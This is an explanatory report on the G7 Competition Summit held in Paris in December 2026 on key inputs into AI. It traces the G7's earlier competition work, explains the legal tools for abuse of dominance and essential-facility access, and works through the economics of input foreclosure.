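# The G7 Competition Summit of December 2026 on key inputs into artificial intelligence

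## The Paris summit and the basics of competition law

On 4 December 2026 France hosted the G7 Competition Summit in Paris. The G7 is a forum of seven large industrial democracies (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) in which the European Union also takes part. France held its rotating presidency in 2026. The G7's competition authorities, which police cartels, monopolies and mergers, have met officials from their governments at such a summit every year since 2021. The theme this time was key inputs into artificial intelligence, meaning the resources that an AI developer needs and cannot easily replace. According to the Autorité de la concurrence's *G7 French Presidency hosts Competition Summit regarding key inputs into Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the hosts were the Autorité de la concurrence (the Autorité), which is France's independent competition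 authority, and the Directorate-General for Competition, Consumer Affairs and Fraud Control (DGCCRF, after its French initials), which belongs to the economy ministry.

In its latest annual report the Autorité de la concurrence (2026) named five such inputs: data, computing power, cloud infrastructure, energy and talent. Computing power is the capacity to train and run AI models. Developers either buy it as chips or rent it from cloud providers, which run data centres that customers use over the internet. Energy mostly means electricity for those data centres, and talent means the researchers and engineers who build the models. The Autorité worries that a few companies may come to control these resources and so shape the market for a long time. It wants competition policy to keep AI markets open and prevent technological dependence, and says it initiated the Paris discussion. Digital Watch's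 *G7 digital and technology ministers agree on priorities on AI* reports that the G7's digital ministers, at a separate Paris meeting under the French presidency, also welcomed the group's work on competition in AI inputs.

The Autorité's announcement gives the summit's date, city, hosts and theme, but not what the participants concluded. It contains no attendance list, programme, quotation or adopted text. The University of Toronto's *G7 Competition Authorities and Policymakers' Meetings* lists at least one public document from each of the 2022 to 2025 summits, so it would be a little unusual if Paris produced none.

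### Who takes part, and what the summit can do

The G7 has nine competition authorities because the United States has two and the European Commission's competition department is counted along with the national authorities. The table draws on the list in the Autorité de la concurrence's *Canada hosts G7 Summit discussing competition issues related to algorithmic pricing* (2025), which dates from the previous summit, in Ottawa.

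| Member | Competition authority |
|---|---|
| United States | Department of Justice; Federal Trade Commission (FTC) |
| Canada | Competition Bureau |
| Japan | Japan Fair Trade Commission |
| Germany | Bundeskartellamt |
| France | Autorité de la concurrence |
| Italy | Autorità Garante della Concorrenza e del Mercato |
| United Kingdom | Competition and Markets Authority |
| European Union | European Commission, Directorate-General for Competition |

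An agency's place on this list does not prove that it attended. The FTC reported that both American agencies took part in the 2024 summit in Rome, which also dealt with AI. The Autorité de la concurrence named no American delegates at the Ottawa summit a year later, though it named delegates from the other six countries, the EU and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that does economic research. American participation matters more for this theme than for most because the largest suppliers of AI chips and cloud services are American companies, over which the American agencies have the most direct authority.

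The policymakers are government representatives ("représentants gouvernementaux"), according to the Autorité de la concurrence's *La France accueille le Sommet des autorités de concurrence du G7* (2026). Unlike the competition authorities, they have a hand in changing the law. An authority applies existing statutes and can only advise on new ones. In October 2026, for example, the German government's planned reform of competition law came before the Bundestag for expert comment. The Bundeskartellamt was one of several experts to comment. Jeglinski (2026), in *Unterschiedliche Auffassungen zur Kartellrechtsnovelle*, reports that it welcomed a new instrument for screening public procurement, while the experts were divided on the reform.

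Benoît Cœuré, the Autorité's president, described the same boundary from the authorities' side two weeks before the summit. His speech in Bonn, the Autorité de la concurrence's *10ème Journée franco-allemande de la concurrence* (2026), dealt partly with the pressure on merger reviews to take account of wider aims such as the ecological transition, competitiveness, economic sovereignty and resilience. Cœuré accepted that authorities must consider what role these aims can play, but he did not want to lead people to expect that authorities would settle "trade-offs which only elected politicians can decide on". AI inputs can easily create such trade-offs. A government might want data centres built quickly by whichever company can pay for them, even if its competition authority would rather see more suppliers. Bringing officials from both into the same room at least lets them discuss the disagreement.

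The summit cannot fine a company or bind a member. Each authority draws its powers from national or EU law, and a G7 text adds nothing to them. Even the 2024 communiqué, a joint statement devoted to competition in AI, set out no specific enforcement actions or concrete policies, as the law firm Mintz pointed out in *G7 Competition Authorities, Including DOJ and FTC, Release Joint Statement* (2024). The summit does let members compare cases and methods, which can be very useful when the same company operates in all their markets. In Bonn, Cœuré cited the French and German authorities' joint work on Apple as an example of what cooperation can achieve. But those two authorities apply the same EU competition rules and belong to a standing European network, while the G7 as a whole has no shared competition law.

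### The two French hosts

The Autorité de la concurrence describes itself on its home page as an independent authority responsible for ensuring competition in France and combating anticompetitive practices. It is independent in that no minister can tell it how to decide a case. Its investigators, under a general rapporteur, build the file, and a separate board decides whether the company broke the law and sets any penalty. The company can challenge the decision in court. In 2025 the Autorité issued 354 opinions and decisions and imposed €379.3 million in penalties, according to Satellifacts' *Autorité de la concurrence* (2026), which took the figures from Cœuré's annual press presentation.

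The DGCCRF, under its director general Sarah Lacoche, is part of a ministry and answers to a minister. It also has a broader job, covering consumer protection and fraud as well as competition. France explained the division of labour to the OECD's competition committee in June 2026, in the note *L’articulation entre politique de la concurrence et politique à l'égard des consommateurs* (OECD, 2026). The DGCCRF has inspectors across the country, who may also ask questions that bear on competition when they check whether a business respects consumer law. If something looks wrong, the DGCCRF passes the lead to the Autorité, which decides whether to take up the case.

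The Paris summit had one host that rules on companies' conduct and one that works for the government. Canada had used the same arrangement in Ottawa, where the Competition Bureau co-hosted with the Department of Innovation, Science and Economic Development.

On the day of the summit, the French presidency also announced that Emmanuel Macron intends to reappoint Cœuré as head of the Autorité, on the prime minister's proposal. Before the appointment is final, a committee of each chamber of parliament must give its view, according to the Élysée's *Proposition de renouvellement de Benoît Cœuré à la présidence* (2026).

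### The legal tools

The main tools of competition authorities are general ones that were not designed for AI. They differ in what triggers them, what an authority must prove and what it can order.

The competition rule that comes up most often in disputes over large technology companies is the ban on abuse of dominance. A firm is dominant when its market power is strong enough to let it act largely independently of its rivals and customers. Dominance itself is not an offence, and a company may win it on merit, but it may not misuse the market power that comes with it. In political debate, people use the word more loosely, and domination in that sense is not enough to establish an abuse. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 37* (2026) records a hearing in May 2026 at which two officials of the Autorité appeared before a parliamentary inquiry into France's digital dependence. Sophie-Laurence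 Roy, in the chair, opened by noting how often earlier hearings had turned to the domination of American giants.

An abuse case therefore takes several steps. The authority first defines the market by asking which other products customers could realistically turn to. It then establishes whether the firm dominates that market. Finally, it examines the conduct itself, such as an unjustified refusal to supply, or tying, which means selling one product only together with another. The firm can answer that it had a legitimate reason. If that answer fails, the authority can fine the firm and order it to stop the conduct. *Port de Longoni à Mayotte* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the Autorité de la concurrence fined several companies of the Nel group €2.1 million for abusing a dominant position in cargo handling at the port of Longoni in Mayotte, a French island territory in the Indian Ocean.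 Abuse cases have often involved ports over the decades, and the comparison with AI is plausible, because a business that depends on a facility and has no alternative is exposed to whoever runs it. The exposure is worse if the operator also competes with that business, since the operator may then gain from denying the input to its rivals or offering it on worse terms, a strategy known as input foreclosure.

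Merger control is the official review of acquisitions, usually before they take effect, and it does not require any wrongdoing. The turnover of the firms involved usually triggers the review. The authority has to predict whether competition would be weaker with the deal than without it. It can approve the deal, approve it on conditions such as the sale of a business, or prohibit it. Lawmakers can change the trigger where they think too many deals escape review, and the Autorité de la concurrence's *Un plus grand nombre d’opérations de concentration dans le commerce de détail* (2026) announced on 30 November 2026 that more retail mergers in France's overseas territories will need its review in advance. Turnover is an awkward trigger for AI, because a young company can have valuable technology and staff long before it has much revenue.

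An authority can also examine a whole sector without accusing anyone. Such a market study ends in findings and recommendations, not a fine, and in France it often takes the form of an opinion. For example, the Autorité de la concurrence's *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026* (2026) assesses competition in AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. According to MLex's *Emergence of AI agents needs close scrutiny, French antitrust enforcers say* (2026), the Autorité asked European enforcers to watch the investments and partnerships that link large technology companies to newer ones, check whether people can switch between AI services on their devices, and look at how agents choose their responses. A December 2025 study by the Autorité covered one of the inputs on the Paris agenda and found that difficulty connecting to the electricity grid and the price of energy can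 affect competition among the companies that build data centres and AI.

Studies are not binding, so a company may ignore their advice. They mainly help the authority, which learns how a market works before a complaint arrives. This is valuable in a field that changes as quickly as AI, although that speed can also make a study out of date within a year or so.

The remaining distinction is timing, which is central to much of the disagreement about AI. Ex post enforcement means bringing cases against particular conduct after it has begun. Authorities enforce the rules on abuse of dominance this way, and the Autorité's case against Apple shows the care and time it takes. Industry associations and online publishers complained to the Autorité about App Tracking Transparency, a window that asks iPhone users to consent before other companies' apps collect their data for advertising. In March 2021,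 the Autorité declined to order emergency measures but continued investigating. Apple introduced the window in France from April 2021, and the Autorité reached its decision on 31 March 2025.

According to the OECD note, the Autorité did not object in principle to a dominant platform protecting privacy beyond what the law requires, but it found the way Apple had done so abusive. Other publishers had to show users a second consent window, which made the process needlessly complicated, while Apple's own apps did not face the same conditions. The Autorité found the design neither necessary nor proportionate to the privacy aim, and judged that smaller publishers suffered most. A flat rule against such consent windows would not have distinguished a legitimate aim from an abusive design. However, publishers had lived with the system for about four years before the ruling.

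Ex ante rules are duties that lawmakers set in advance for certain firms. The leading example is the EU's Digital Markets Act, which the European Commission enforces against "gatekeepers", very large platforms that businesses depend on to reach their customers. For example, a gatekeeper that runs a search engine may not rank its own services more favourably than similar services from rivals. The Commission has to show that the firm is a gatekeeper and that it broke the rule, but does not have to define a market or prove dominance each time. This saves time, but lawmakers must decide beforehand which firms and which kinds of conduct need a rule. Merger control is not clearly ex ante or ex post, because the authority steps in before any harm occurs but still judges each deal separately.

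Some gatekeeper practices fall under the Digital Markets Act and, if the gatekeeper is also dominant, under competition law as well. Cœuré made this point in a speech at France's highest civil court on 28 September 2026, published as the Autorité de la concurrence's *Le problème à trois corps* (2026). The Apple case also involved data protection law. Cœuré argued that authorities can no longer apply these laws in parallel as if they were unrelated, and he described closer work with the DGCCRF, sector regulators and the CNIL, France's data protection authority, as the practical answer.

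## How the G7 and its French hosts came to AI inputs

### The 2019 common understanding

The G7 took up competition policy in 2019, during France's previous presidency. That July, Isabelle de Silva, then president of the Autorité de la concurrence, told the finance ministers at Chantilly that it had not been on the group's agenda before (de Silva, 2019, *Sommet des ministres des finances du G7*). The French presidency had proposed that the competition authorities discuss the digital economy together, and the Autorité steered the talks. The heads of the authorities met in Paris alongside OECD meetings and in Colombia at the annual conference of the International Competition Network, a worldwide association of competition authorities. On 5 June 2019 they adopted a joint text, the common understanding on competition and the digital economy.

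They wanted a text that every authority could fully endorse, which probably explains why it is so general. The authorities agreed that the digital economy brings the most benefit when its markets stay competitive, and that existing competition law "generally provides competition authorities with the tools and flexibility" to tackle misconduct there. They asked governments to check whether laws make it needlessly hard for newcomers to enter digital markets. De Silva acknowledged that the authorities might still differ over particular digital issues.

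The common understanding committed the authorities to cooperate more closely, including on current cross-border cases, but it did not commit governments to anything. Although De Silva had consulted the finance ministers' deputies, only the authorities adopted the text.

AI played a small part in this. In her speech, De Silva said that machine learning makes companies' conduct harder to analyse. Of the five inputs on the Paris agenda in 2026, she mentioned only data, saying that a platform that has accumulated a great deal of it may be hard to challenge. She suggested blockchain and new forms of payment as topics for future work.

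The authorities continued this work under the United Kingdom's presidency in 2021, when they published a compendium of what each was doing about digital markets and the group set out shared policy objectives. According to the Autorité de la concurrence, new editions followed under Germany in 2022 and Japan in 2023.

### Rome, October 2024

The phrase "key inputs" appeared in American policy before the G7 adopted it as a theme. In an executive order of October 2023, President Joe Biden called for more competition in AI and for action on "risks arising from concentrated control of key inputs", according to *Fostering AI Innovation and Competition*, an analysis by IAI, an Italian institute for international affairs. A year later the G7 devoted a competition summit to AI.

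Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, hosted the G7 competition summit in Rome on 3 and 4 October 2024. To prepare, according to its *G7 Competition Authorities against AI risks* (2024), the AGCM set up a working group on AI and brought a technical paper, which the delegates discussed on the first day. On the second day they discussed policy, starting from an OECD paper on how regulation and enforcement work together to limit the market power of large platforms. The participants also published a discussion paper summarizing a year of talks between the authorities on specific concerns about AI.

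The Autorité de la concurrence (2024) lists several concerns discussed in Rome about the AI value chain, the stages from chips and data centres through models to the products people use. At the start of the chain, a few companies may control inputs that every developer needs, which makes it hard for new developers to enter. Some large companies are also strong at several stages. A company that rents out computing power and sells its own model might, for example, give that model better terms than a rival's. Another concern was partnerships between large digital companies and young AI developers, which can bring a developer money and computing power but also bind it to a company it might otherwise have challenged. Near the end of the chain, pricing software may help competitors keep prices high, a risk known as algorithmic collusion. The discussions also covered risks to copyright, consumers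 and personal data.

The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, in its analysis of the joint statement, counts five key inputs: data, specialised chips, cloud computing, talent and foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that other companies build products on. The list that the Autorité drew up for Paris adds energy and leaves out foundation models. This limits the list to what a company needs to build a model, but many companies never build one. A company that sells a legal or medical assistant built on someone else's model depends on that model as much as the model's developer depends on chips.

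In Rome, the participants answered these concerns with guiding principles. They wanted fair access to key inputs, no collusion, AI systems that work with other companies' systems, and users to be able to take their data with them when they switch. They also asked companies to be open about what their AI can do and how they use it. Norton Rose Fulbright reads the principles as leaving room to require some suppliers to make components such as training data openly available. It warns that this would raise serious questions about privacy and security and could reduce the value of a company's investments. The objection has some force, since a developer that must hand over its training data has less reason to pay for good data.

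The Rome text had broader backing than the 2019 text because policymakers and the authorities adopted it together. They declared a shared commitment to protect competition in AI and called for timely intervention, effective use of existing law, more technical expertise and more cooperation. The text included no specific enforcement actions or policies, so it would be difficult to show that a member had failed to do what it promised.

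### Ottawa, October 2025

Canada chose a narrower subject, algorithmic pricing, for the summit of 1 and 2 October 2025. Algorithmic pricing means letting software set or recommend prices, often in response to demand and competitors' prices. It is usually lawful and may even strengthen competition, but it becomes a problem when it has the same result as an illegal agreement. Norton Rose Fulbright describes several ways this can happen. Companies that already have a secret agreement can use software to carry it out. Competitors can buy the same software from one supplier, which then acts as a go-between even if they never speak to each other. Or each company can use its own software, and the programs end up avoiding price cuts. The last case is the hardest for the law because there may be no agreement for an authority to find.

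Canada was pursuing algorithmic collusion, one item on the Rome list, and leaving inputs aside. At Canada's request, the OECD wrote a scoping note on algorithmic collusion, and the authorities updated their compendium again. Neither document commits anyone to act, and the Autorité de la concurrence mentions no joint statement like the one from Rome. In Ottawa, Cœuré confirmed that France would host the next competition meeting. The theme was open again, and the French authority had been working on AI inputs for some time.

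### The Autorité's own work

The Autorité has studied AI roughly in the order of the value chain. It published an opinion on cloud computing in June 2023 and one on generative AI (models that produce text, images or code) in June 2024. Mondaq's *French competition authority's new thinking* dates the study of AI and energy to 17 December 2025 and notes that this focus took competition thinking on AI in a new direction. That study probably explains why energy was added to the list. The Autorité published its opinion on AI agents in July 2026.

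The generative AI opinion, numbered 24-A-05, looked at the resources a company needs to train a model, and much of it anticipated what was said in Rome. Norton Rose Fulbright points out that the Rome warning about dominant companies "acquiring critical talent" echoed concerns that several authorities had already raised, including the Autorité in this opinion. The Autorité was concerned about deals in which a large company hires a start-up developer's team or its most important staff. The opinion also discussed algorithmic collusion, the subject of a 2019 study by the Autorité and the Bundeskartellamt.

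Cloud providers run marketplaces where customers can rent access to models from different developers, an arrangement known as "model as a service". In its 2024 opinion, the Autorité encouraged the European Commission to consider designating the companies that run these marketplaces as gatekeepers for that service under the Digital Markets Act. The reasoning is that a cloud provider with its own model, or a stake in a developer, may have an interest in which models its customers see first.

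Opinion 26-A-05 covered AI agents, which are further down the chain. The Autorité de la concurrence opened its inquiry in January 2026 and adopted the opinion on 17 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Competition Authority released report on competition in the AI agents sector* (2026). It received about 40 contributions to a public consultation and ran an experiment with two agents to see how they recommend products and refer to their sources. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together held more than 84% of the global market in May 2026, according to the Autorité.

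Entering this market is fairly easy but growing in it is much harder, which may explain such a high share. The Autorité de la concurrence's *AI agents* explains that instead of training a model, a newcomer can build on another developer's, including open-source models that cloud providers offer. Growing is harder because large digital companies can place their agents inside phones, browsers and office software that people already use, while a newcomer has to pay to reach each user. Those companies also have search engines and data on how people behave, which competitors cannot reasonably copy.

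Cost is a further barrier. The Autorité found that the total cost of inference, which means running a trained model to answer a request, substantially exceeds that of training and rises with use. It is especially high for agents, because they work through a task in several stages. Much of the cost comes from energy consumption. A company that doesn't train its own model therefore still needs a great deal of two key inputs, computing power and electricity, and needs more as it wins customers.

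The Autorité also looked at what happens once people rely on agents. An agent that answers questions or recommends products stands between customers and the businesses that used to deal with them directly. Agents currently send less than 5% of online shops' traffic, but the share could reach 20 to 25% by 2030. Shops might then depend on how an agent ranks them, and the agent's owner might favour its own services. The European Commission has already taken interim measures against Meta to restore free access to WhatsApp for competing AI assistants. Users may also face lock-in, where changing supplier is unattractive because an agent that has kept a long history of their requests is more useful to them than a new one.

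The forecast for 2030 is naturally uncertain, and the Autorité itself considers it too early for definite scenarios. This caution shaped its six recommendations:

- Authorities should use existing law fully and try non-binding guidance before new rules. Any new rules should come from the EU.
- Competition authorities should watch investments in rival developers, users' choice of agent and how agents rank services.
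- The Commission should continue its work on marketplaces for models and consider bringing them under the Digital Markets Act.
- Public bodies should help users compare agents, and regulators, the DGCCRF in particular, should enforce consumer and digital law.
- Companies should let rival agents work with their services and let users move their data to another agent.
- The technical standards for shopping through agents should be open, so that no dominant company controls them.

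Most of the companies and institutions that answered the consultation also preferred a stable set of rules. They argued that plenty of law already applies and that new rules take too long to write in such a fast-moving field. That speed could equally be a reason to act early, and the Autorité left room for specific measures where an innovation warrants them.

The Autorité de la concurrence says in its *Rapport annuel 2025* that it initiated the Paris discussion. Its president, Cœuré, has chaired the OECD's competition committee since 2025, according to the same report. The OECD wrote background papers for Rome and Ottawa, so he was well placed to move the subject forward in both organisations.

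### Évian and the suspended models

The G7's digital ministers, like its competition authorities, discussed access to AI in 2026. At their Paris meeting on 29 May, the ministers welcomed the authorities' work on AI inputs but "only nodded to AI's energy impact", in the words of CP24's *Digital G7 reaches limited deal on child protection, AI energy impact* (2026).

Two weeks later the subject became much more urgent. *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) recounts that on 12 June the US government ordered the American developer Anthropic to suspend two of its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Associated Press' *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026) reports that the government cited an unspecified national security concern and barred all non-Americans from the models, inside or outside the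 United States. To comply, Anthropic had to cut off every customer worldwide, including Americans, and it did so without advance notice.

The G7 leaders met at Évian-les-Bains, in the French Alps, from 15 to 17 June. On his way there, Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney told reporters that the suspension showed a need to "build out and diversify". Zach Meyers of CERRE, a Brussels think tank, told the Associated Press that Europe, Canada and others could be extremely vulnerable if they lost access to advanced models.

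The episode was alarming because a foreign government had ordered the cut-off, for reasons unrelated to the customers' conduct or any commercial dispute. In the usual competition case, a dominant company withholds an input because it gains by weakening a rival. Here the supplier lost business too, and a competition authority would have had no obvious case to bring. More competition among suppliers would have helped only partly, since the three companies with 84% of the market for agents are all American and Washington could presumably give the others a similar order. A customer that wanted protection would need a good alternative outside American jurisdiction, or a model it could run on its own machines. People disagree about whether competition law should cover this kind of dependence.

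The leaders discussed AI on the last day with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to Bitter, chief executives of AI companies had never before joined a working session with G7 leaders. Smaller developers from the other member countries also attended, including Mistral from France and Cohere from Canada. Bitter takes the guest list as a sign that the other members see dependence on the United States as a liability. WGAU's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI* (2026) reports that the French president, Emmanuel Macron, urged the United States to share its most advanced AI. DPA's *G7 leaders seek common ground on AI access and safeguards* (2026) describes access to advanced systems as a key topic of the summit.

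The leaders agreed to share data and impartial evaluations of AI models and to work towards common standards for assessing them. They also asked an existing group of cyber experts to exchange more information where appropriate. These commitments may well improve safety, but none obliges a supplier or its government to keep a model available. Macron said he expected progress on wider access within weeks, and reports followed of an American-led programme for "trusted partners". Such a programme would give its members better access, but the US government would still decide whether they kept it. The other G7 members are spending heavily on their own AI and computing.

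The digital ministers had welcomed the work on inputs before the order, so the theme of the Paris competition summit did not come from the suspension. But the suspension gave the delegates a recent example of an input becoming unavailable overnight.

### What the meetings have led to

The clearest results of the G7's competition work are an annual summit, which grew out of France's initiative in 2019, and the authorities' compendium, which has had four editions. Officials can use the compendium to look up how Japan or Canada handles a problem in digital markets. This is real joint work, but it describes what the authorities do without changing it.

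Laws and cases are harder to trace to the G7. The Autorité de la concurrence credits the summits with neither, and Norton Rose Fulbright names none that grew out of them. The dates often rule out a connection. The American investigations of the chipmaker Nvidia and of OpenAI, and the French investigation of graphics cards, were under way before the Rome summit. The EU's Digital Markets Act entered into force in November 2022, after the 2019 common understanding. But the authorities had stressed in 2019 that existing competition law was generally sufficient and that regulation could itself harm competition, so the common understanding is an unlikely source for the Act.

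The Apple case is the sort of cooperation the authorities promised one another in 2019. But Cœuré did not mention the G7 when he praised the case in the Bonn speech. The French and German authorities would very likely have worked together without a G7 text, because they share a European network and hold their own regular meetings.

National authorities' influence on the G7 is easier to see than the reverse. The Autorité raised the hiring of key staff in June 2024, and the Rome statement included a warning about it that October. The G7's influence on regulators is slower. The Autorité first asked the Commission to consider marketplaces for models in 2024, the Rome participants endorsed fair access to inputs a few months later, and in July 2026 the Autorité was still asking the Commission to consider designating those marketplaces. By then the Commission had opened market investigations into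 cloud services, but the Autorité did not attribute them to the G7.

This test may be too demanding. Officials may handle a case differently after talking to a colleague abroad, and nobody would record the reason. Cœuré's own expectations are modest. In a September 2026 speech in Xi'an (Autorité de la concurrence, *2026 National Fair Competition Conference of China*, 2026), he argued that full convergence of national competition rules cannot be the goal, because they rest on different laws and constitutional traditions. He wanted dialogue between authorities to preserve trust, help them understand new technology together and make their policies less likely to diverge. He was speaking about international cooperation in general, and named the International Competition Network and the OECD as places for it. Success by that standard is hard to observe because it consists partly of avoiding conflicts.

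## What makes an input "key" and how its owner can shut out rivals

An input is key if an AI developer needs it and cannot easily replace it, either by buying from another supplier or by making its own. Both can be hard, as Jackson and Hogg explain in *Competition in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), a background paper for the OECD. Changing supplier can mean rewriting software or reconfiguring a data centre. Making the input takes a great deal of capital, enough sales to cover the fixed costs, and time. Data centres can take years to build and connect, and chip plants take longer.

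Whether an input is key depends on who needs it, for what purpose and how soon. The largest cloud companies can design their own chips, but a start-up usually cannot. Japan's competition authority found stronger competition among suppliers of chips for running models than among suppliers of chips for training them, according to the OECD's *Compte rendu de la table ronde sur la concurrence dans le secteur* (2026). The Autorité's list of five inputs is a good guide to where problems may arise, but a developer that complains about a supplier would still have to explain why it could not use another one.

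Officials use the phrase "key inputs" fairly loosely. The OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure* (2025) applies it to computing power, network capacity and energy. Auger and Villani (2026) apply it to chips and data in *Which Competition Policy Should be Adopted to Support Growth*, a French Treasury paper. They worry that if a few suppliers control these inputs, developers with potentially better models may never get started. The phrase has no legal force in either paper.

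### Costly, scarce and essential inputs

An input can be very expensive without being key. If ten suppliers offer similar equipment at similar prices, a developer that one of them turns away can go to the other nine. The price may still keep small developers out of the market, but no supplier is excluding them, so funding would help them more than action by a competition authority. Access to a software interface, by contrast, may cost almost nothing and still be key, because a product that has to work with someone else's system is useless without it.

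Scarcity is harder to distinguish from control. At the OECD roundtable where Japan presented its findings, the organisation's staff reported severe shortages in several markets for server memory. A shortage raises prices for every buyer, whether or not any supplier is trying to weaken a rival. It can also help new suppliers, because customers who cannot get what they want look elsewhere. Jackson and Hogg note that several smaller data-centre operators appeared to have won large orders this way.

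A shortage becomes a competition problem when the supplier also competes with some of its customers, because it may then put its own projects or preferred partners first. Outsiders can't easily tell whether it has done so, since any supplier in a shortage has to delay or turn away some customers. An authority could check whether the supplier followed a neutral rule, such as filling orders by date, and whether it changed the rule once a customer became a competitor.

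A key input only has to be hard to replace. The legal term "essential facility" is much narrower, covering only what is more or less impossible to do without. In a 1992 decision about a port, the European Commission defined it as infrastructure without which competitors cannot serve their customers, according to *The “Essential Facilities” Doctrine in EC Competition Law* (1999). The law may force the owner of an essential facility to share it with competitors.

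### When the law can force an owner to share

The EU's leading case on compulsory access is the Court of Justice's *Oscar Bronner* (1998). Bronner published the Austrian daily *Der Standard*, which had 3.6% of national circulation, and offered to pay a reasonable price to use the home-delivery service of its competitor Mediaprint. Mediaprint's two papers had 46.8% of circulation, and it ran the only nationwide service that brought newspapers to subscribers early in the morning. Bronner argued that the post came too late in the day and that it had too few subscribers to run its own delivery service.

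The Court ruled against Bronner. Even if Mediaprint was dominant in home delivery, its refusal would be an abuse only if three conditions held together:

- The refusal was likely to eliminate all competition in daily newspapers from the company asking for access.
- Mediaprint had no objective justification for refusing.
- The service was indispensable to that company's business, with no actual or potential substitute.

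Bronner failed on the last condition. Publishers could also sell through the post, shops and kiosks, even if these were less advantageous. Bronner would also have had to show, at the very least, that a second delivery service would not be viable for papers with a circulation comparable to Mediaprint's, not just that it would lose money for a paper as small as *Der Standard*.

A small AI developer would find this test hard to meet. A start-up could not demand space in a large company's private data centres just because it could not afford to build its own. It would have to show that building a second set of data centres would be unprofitable even for a company as large as the owner. Since several large companies already run their own, the claim would probably fail. The start-up would have a better chance with an input that only one company in the world can make.

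This strictness is meant to protect freedom of contract and investment. Advocate General Jacobs, who advised the Court, stressed that companies generally have a right to choose their trading partners and that "incursions on those rights require careful justification" (reprinted in *Oscar Bronner v Mediaprint (Judgment)*). Mediaprint had spent heavily on its delivery service. A successful company has less reason to build something if competitors can use it, and competitors have less reason to build an alternative.

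Information can be an input too. In the earlier *Magill* case, which the Court discussed in *Bronner*, broadcasters refused to license their programme schedules to a company that wanted to publish a weekly television guide. The Court found an abuse because the circumstances were exceptional: nobody could produce the guide without the schedules, and the refusal kept a new product off the market for which there was potential demand.

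In February 2025 the Court limited the reach of *Bronner* in a case about a phone app. SCL's *CJEU rules that a dominant undertaking’s refusal to ensure that its platform* (2025) reports that Enel X launched JuicePass, an app for finding and reserving electric-car charging stations, in Italy in 2018. Enel asked Google to make the app work with Android Auto, which displays phone apps on a car's screen. Google refused, and the Italian competition authority fined it more than €102 million.

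In *Android Auto (C-233/23)*, the Italian authority had tried to fit the case into the *Bronner* conditions, according to Castillo de la Torre (2025). It treated Android Auto as indispensable because drivers had no equally convenient and safe way to use Enel's app at the wheel. That reasoning was strained because, as Clifford Chance's *The Android Auto Judgment of the EU Court of Justice* (2025) points out, Enel had remained successful without access, and access would only have made its app more attractive.

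The Court decided that indispensability was not required here because Google had created Android Auto for other companies' apps as well as its own, whereas Mediaprint had built its delivery network for its own newspapers. When a dominant company has opened a platform to others in this way, refusing to make an app work with it can be an abuse even if access only makes the app more attractive. Luther's *ECJ facilitates enforcement of claims of app providers against dominant platforms* (2025) reads the judgment as a departure from the *Bronner* criteria. The platform's owner may still refuse if access would endanger the platform's security or is technically impossible, and it may ask for appropriate payment.

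For AI, much now depends on whom the owner built the input for. A computing cluster that a company uses only to train its own models looks like Mediaprint's delivery vans. A cloud service or a marketplace for models exists to serve other companies, so *Android Auto* is the closer precedent. It is less clear whether a court would extend the reasoning from apps on a platform to the supply of scarce physical goods, such as chips.

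### Ability, incentive and effect

A refusal to supply harms competition only in some circumstances. To assess input foreclosure, authorities usually ask whether the supplier can shut out its rivals, whether it would profit from doing so, and whether competition would suffer. A supplier's ability to shut out rivals depends largely on whether the input is key, since a rival with a good alternative will use that instead.

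A supplier's incentive to shut out a rival depends partly on how much it earns from each customer. Suppose a supplier earns 40 on each unit of an input it sells to a rival. It also has a downstream arm, a division that uses the same input to make a competing product. The arm earns 100 on each product it sells, in addition to the 40 the company makes on the input. A customer of the arm is therefore worth 140 to the company, compared with 40 for a customer of the rival.

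If the supplier cuts off a rival that has 100 customers, it loses 40 on each of them, or 4,000 in total. It gains 140 for every customer who switches to its own downstream business, so it comes out ahead if at least 29 of them switch. In general, cutting off the rival is profitable if the share of customers who switch is greater than *u*/(*u* + *d*), where *u* is the margin on the input and *d* is the margin downstream. In this example, that share is 40/140, or about 29%.

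With a margin of 75 on the input and 25 downstream, the result is very different.

| | Lower input margin | Higher input margin |
|---|---|---|
| Margin on the input | 40 | 75 |
| Margin on the downstream product | 100 | 25 |
| Loss on each customer of the rival | 40 | 75 |
| Gain on each customer who switches | 140 | 100 |
| Share that must switch for refusal to pay | 29% | 75% |

A supplier with a high margin on its input already makes most of the profit when a rival wins the customer, so refusing to supply that rival risks a lot of money for a small gain. Because a high margin is often a sign of market power, the supplier most able to shut out its rivals may have the least immediate reason to do so.

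The European Commission described a calculation of this kind, which it calls a critical switching rate, at the OECD roundtable. It had used it in 2023 to review the chipmaker Broadcom's purchase of VMware. Broadcom was dominant in a type of adapter that connects servers to storage, and VMware was the main supplier of virtualisation software, which lets many users share the same hardware. The Commission feared that the merged company would make VMware's software work less well with competing adapters. This would have been profitable only if many customers switched to Broadcom's adapters.

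The Commission still found an incentive because customers choose the software themselves and invest heavily in it and in training their staff, while equipment manufacturers choose the adapter. A customer who found that the two no longer worked well together would be more likely to change adapters than to abandon VMware. Broadcom won approval by promising, among other things, to give competitors the interfaces and technical support they needed at the same time as its own hardware team received them.

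The simple sum can also be wrong in either direction. It assumes that the supplier loses every customer who does not switch to its own arm, but some may go to another competitor that still buys the same input. If half of them did so in the first example, the supplier would keep an average of 40 on each customer who did not switch to its arm, and the share that had to switch would fall from 29% to about 17%.

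Instead of refusing to supply a rival, a supplier can deliver late, raise the price or hold back the newest version. Economists call this partial foreclosure, and it can be profitable even when a complete refusal is not. Suppose that only 20 of the rival's 100 customers would switch to the arm after a complete refusal. The supplier would lose 4,000 and gain 2,800, so refusal would be unprofitable. But if a delay drove away 25 customers and 15 of them chose the arm, the supplier would lose 1,000, gain 2,100 and go on selling to the rival for the other 75. Partial foreclosure is also harder to detect, because deliveries run late for many innocent reasons.

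In a market with shortages, capacity affects the calculation more than anything else. The supplier loses the 40 only if it cannot sell the unit to anyone else. When buyers are queuing, it can sell the rival's units to another customer at the same price, so refusing the rival costs it nothing. However, its arm also needs spare capacity to serve the customers who switch. If the arm's data centres are full, the supplier does not gain the 140.

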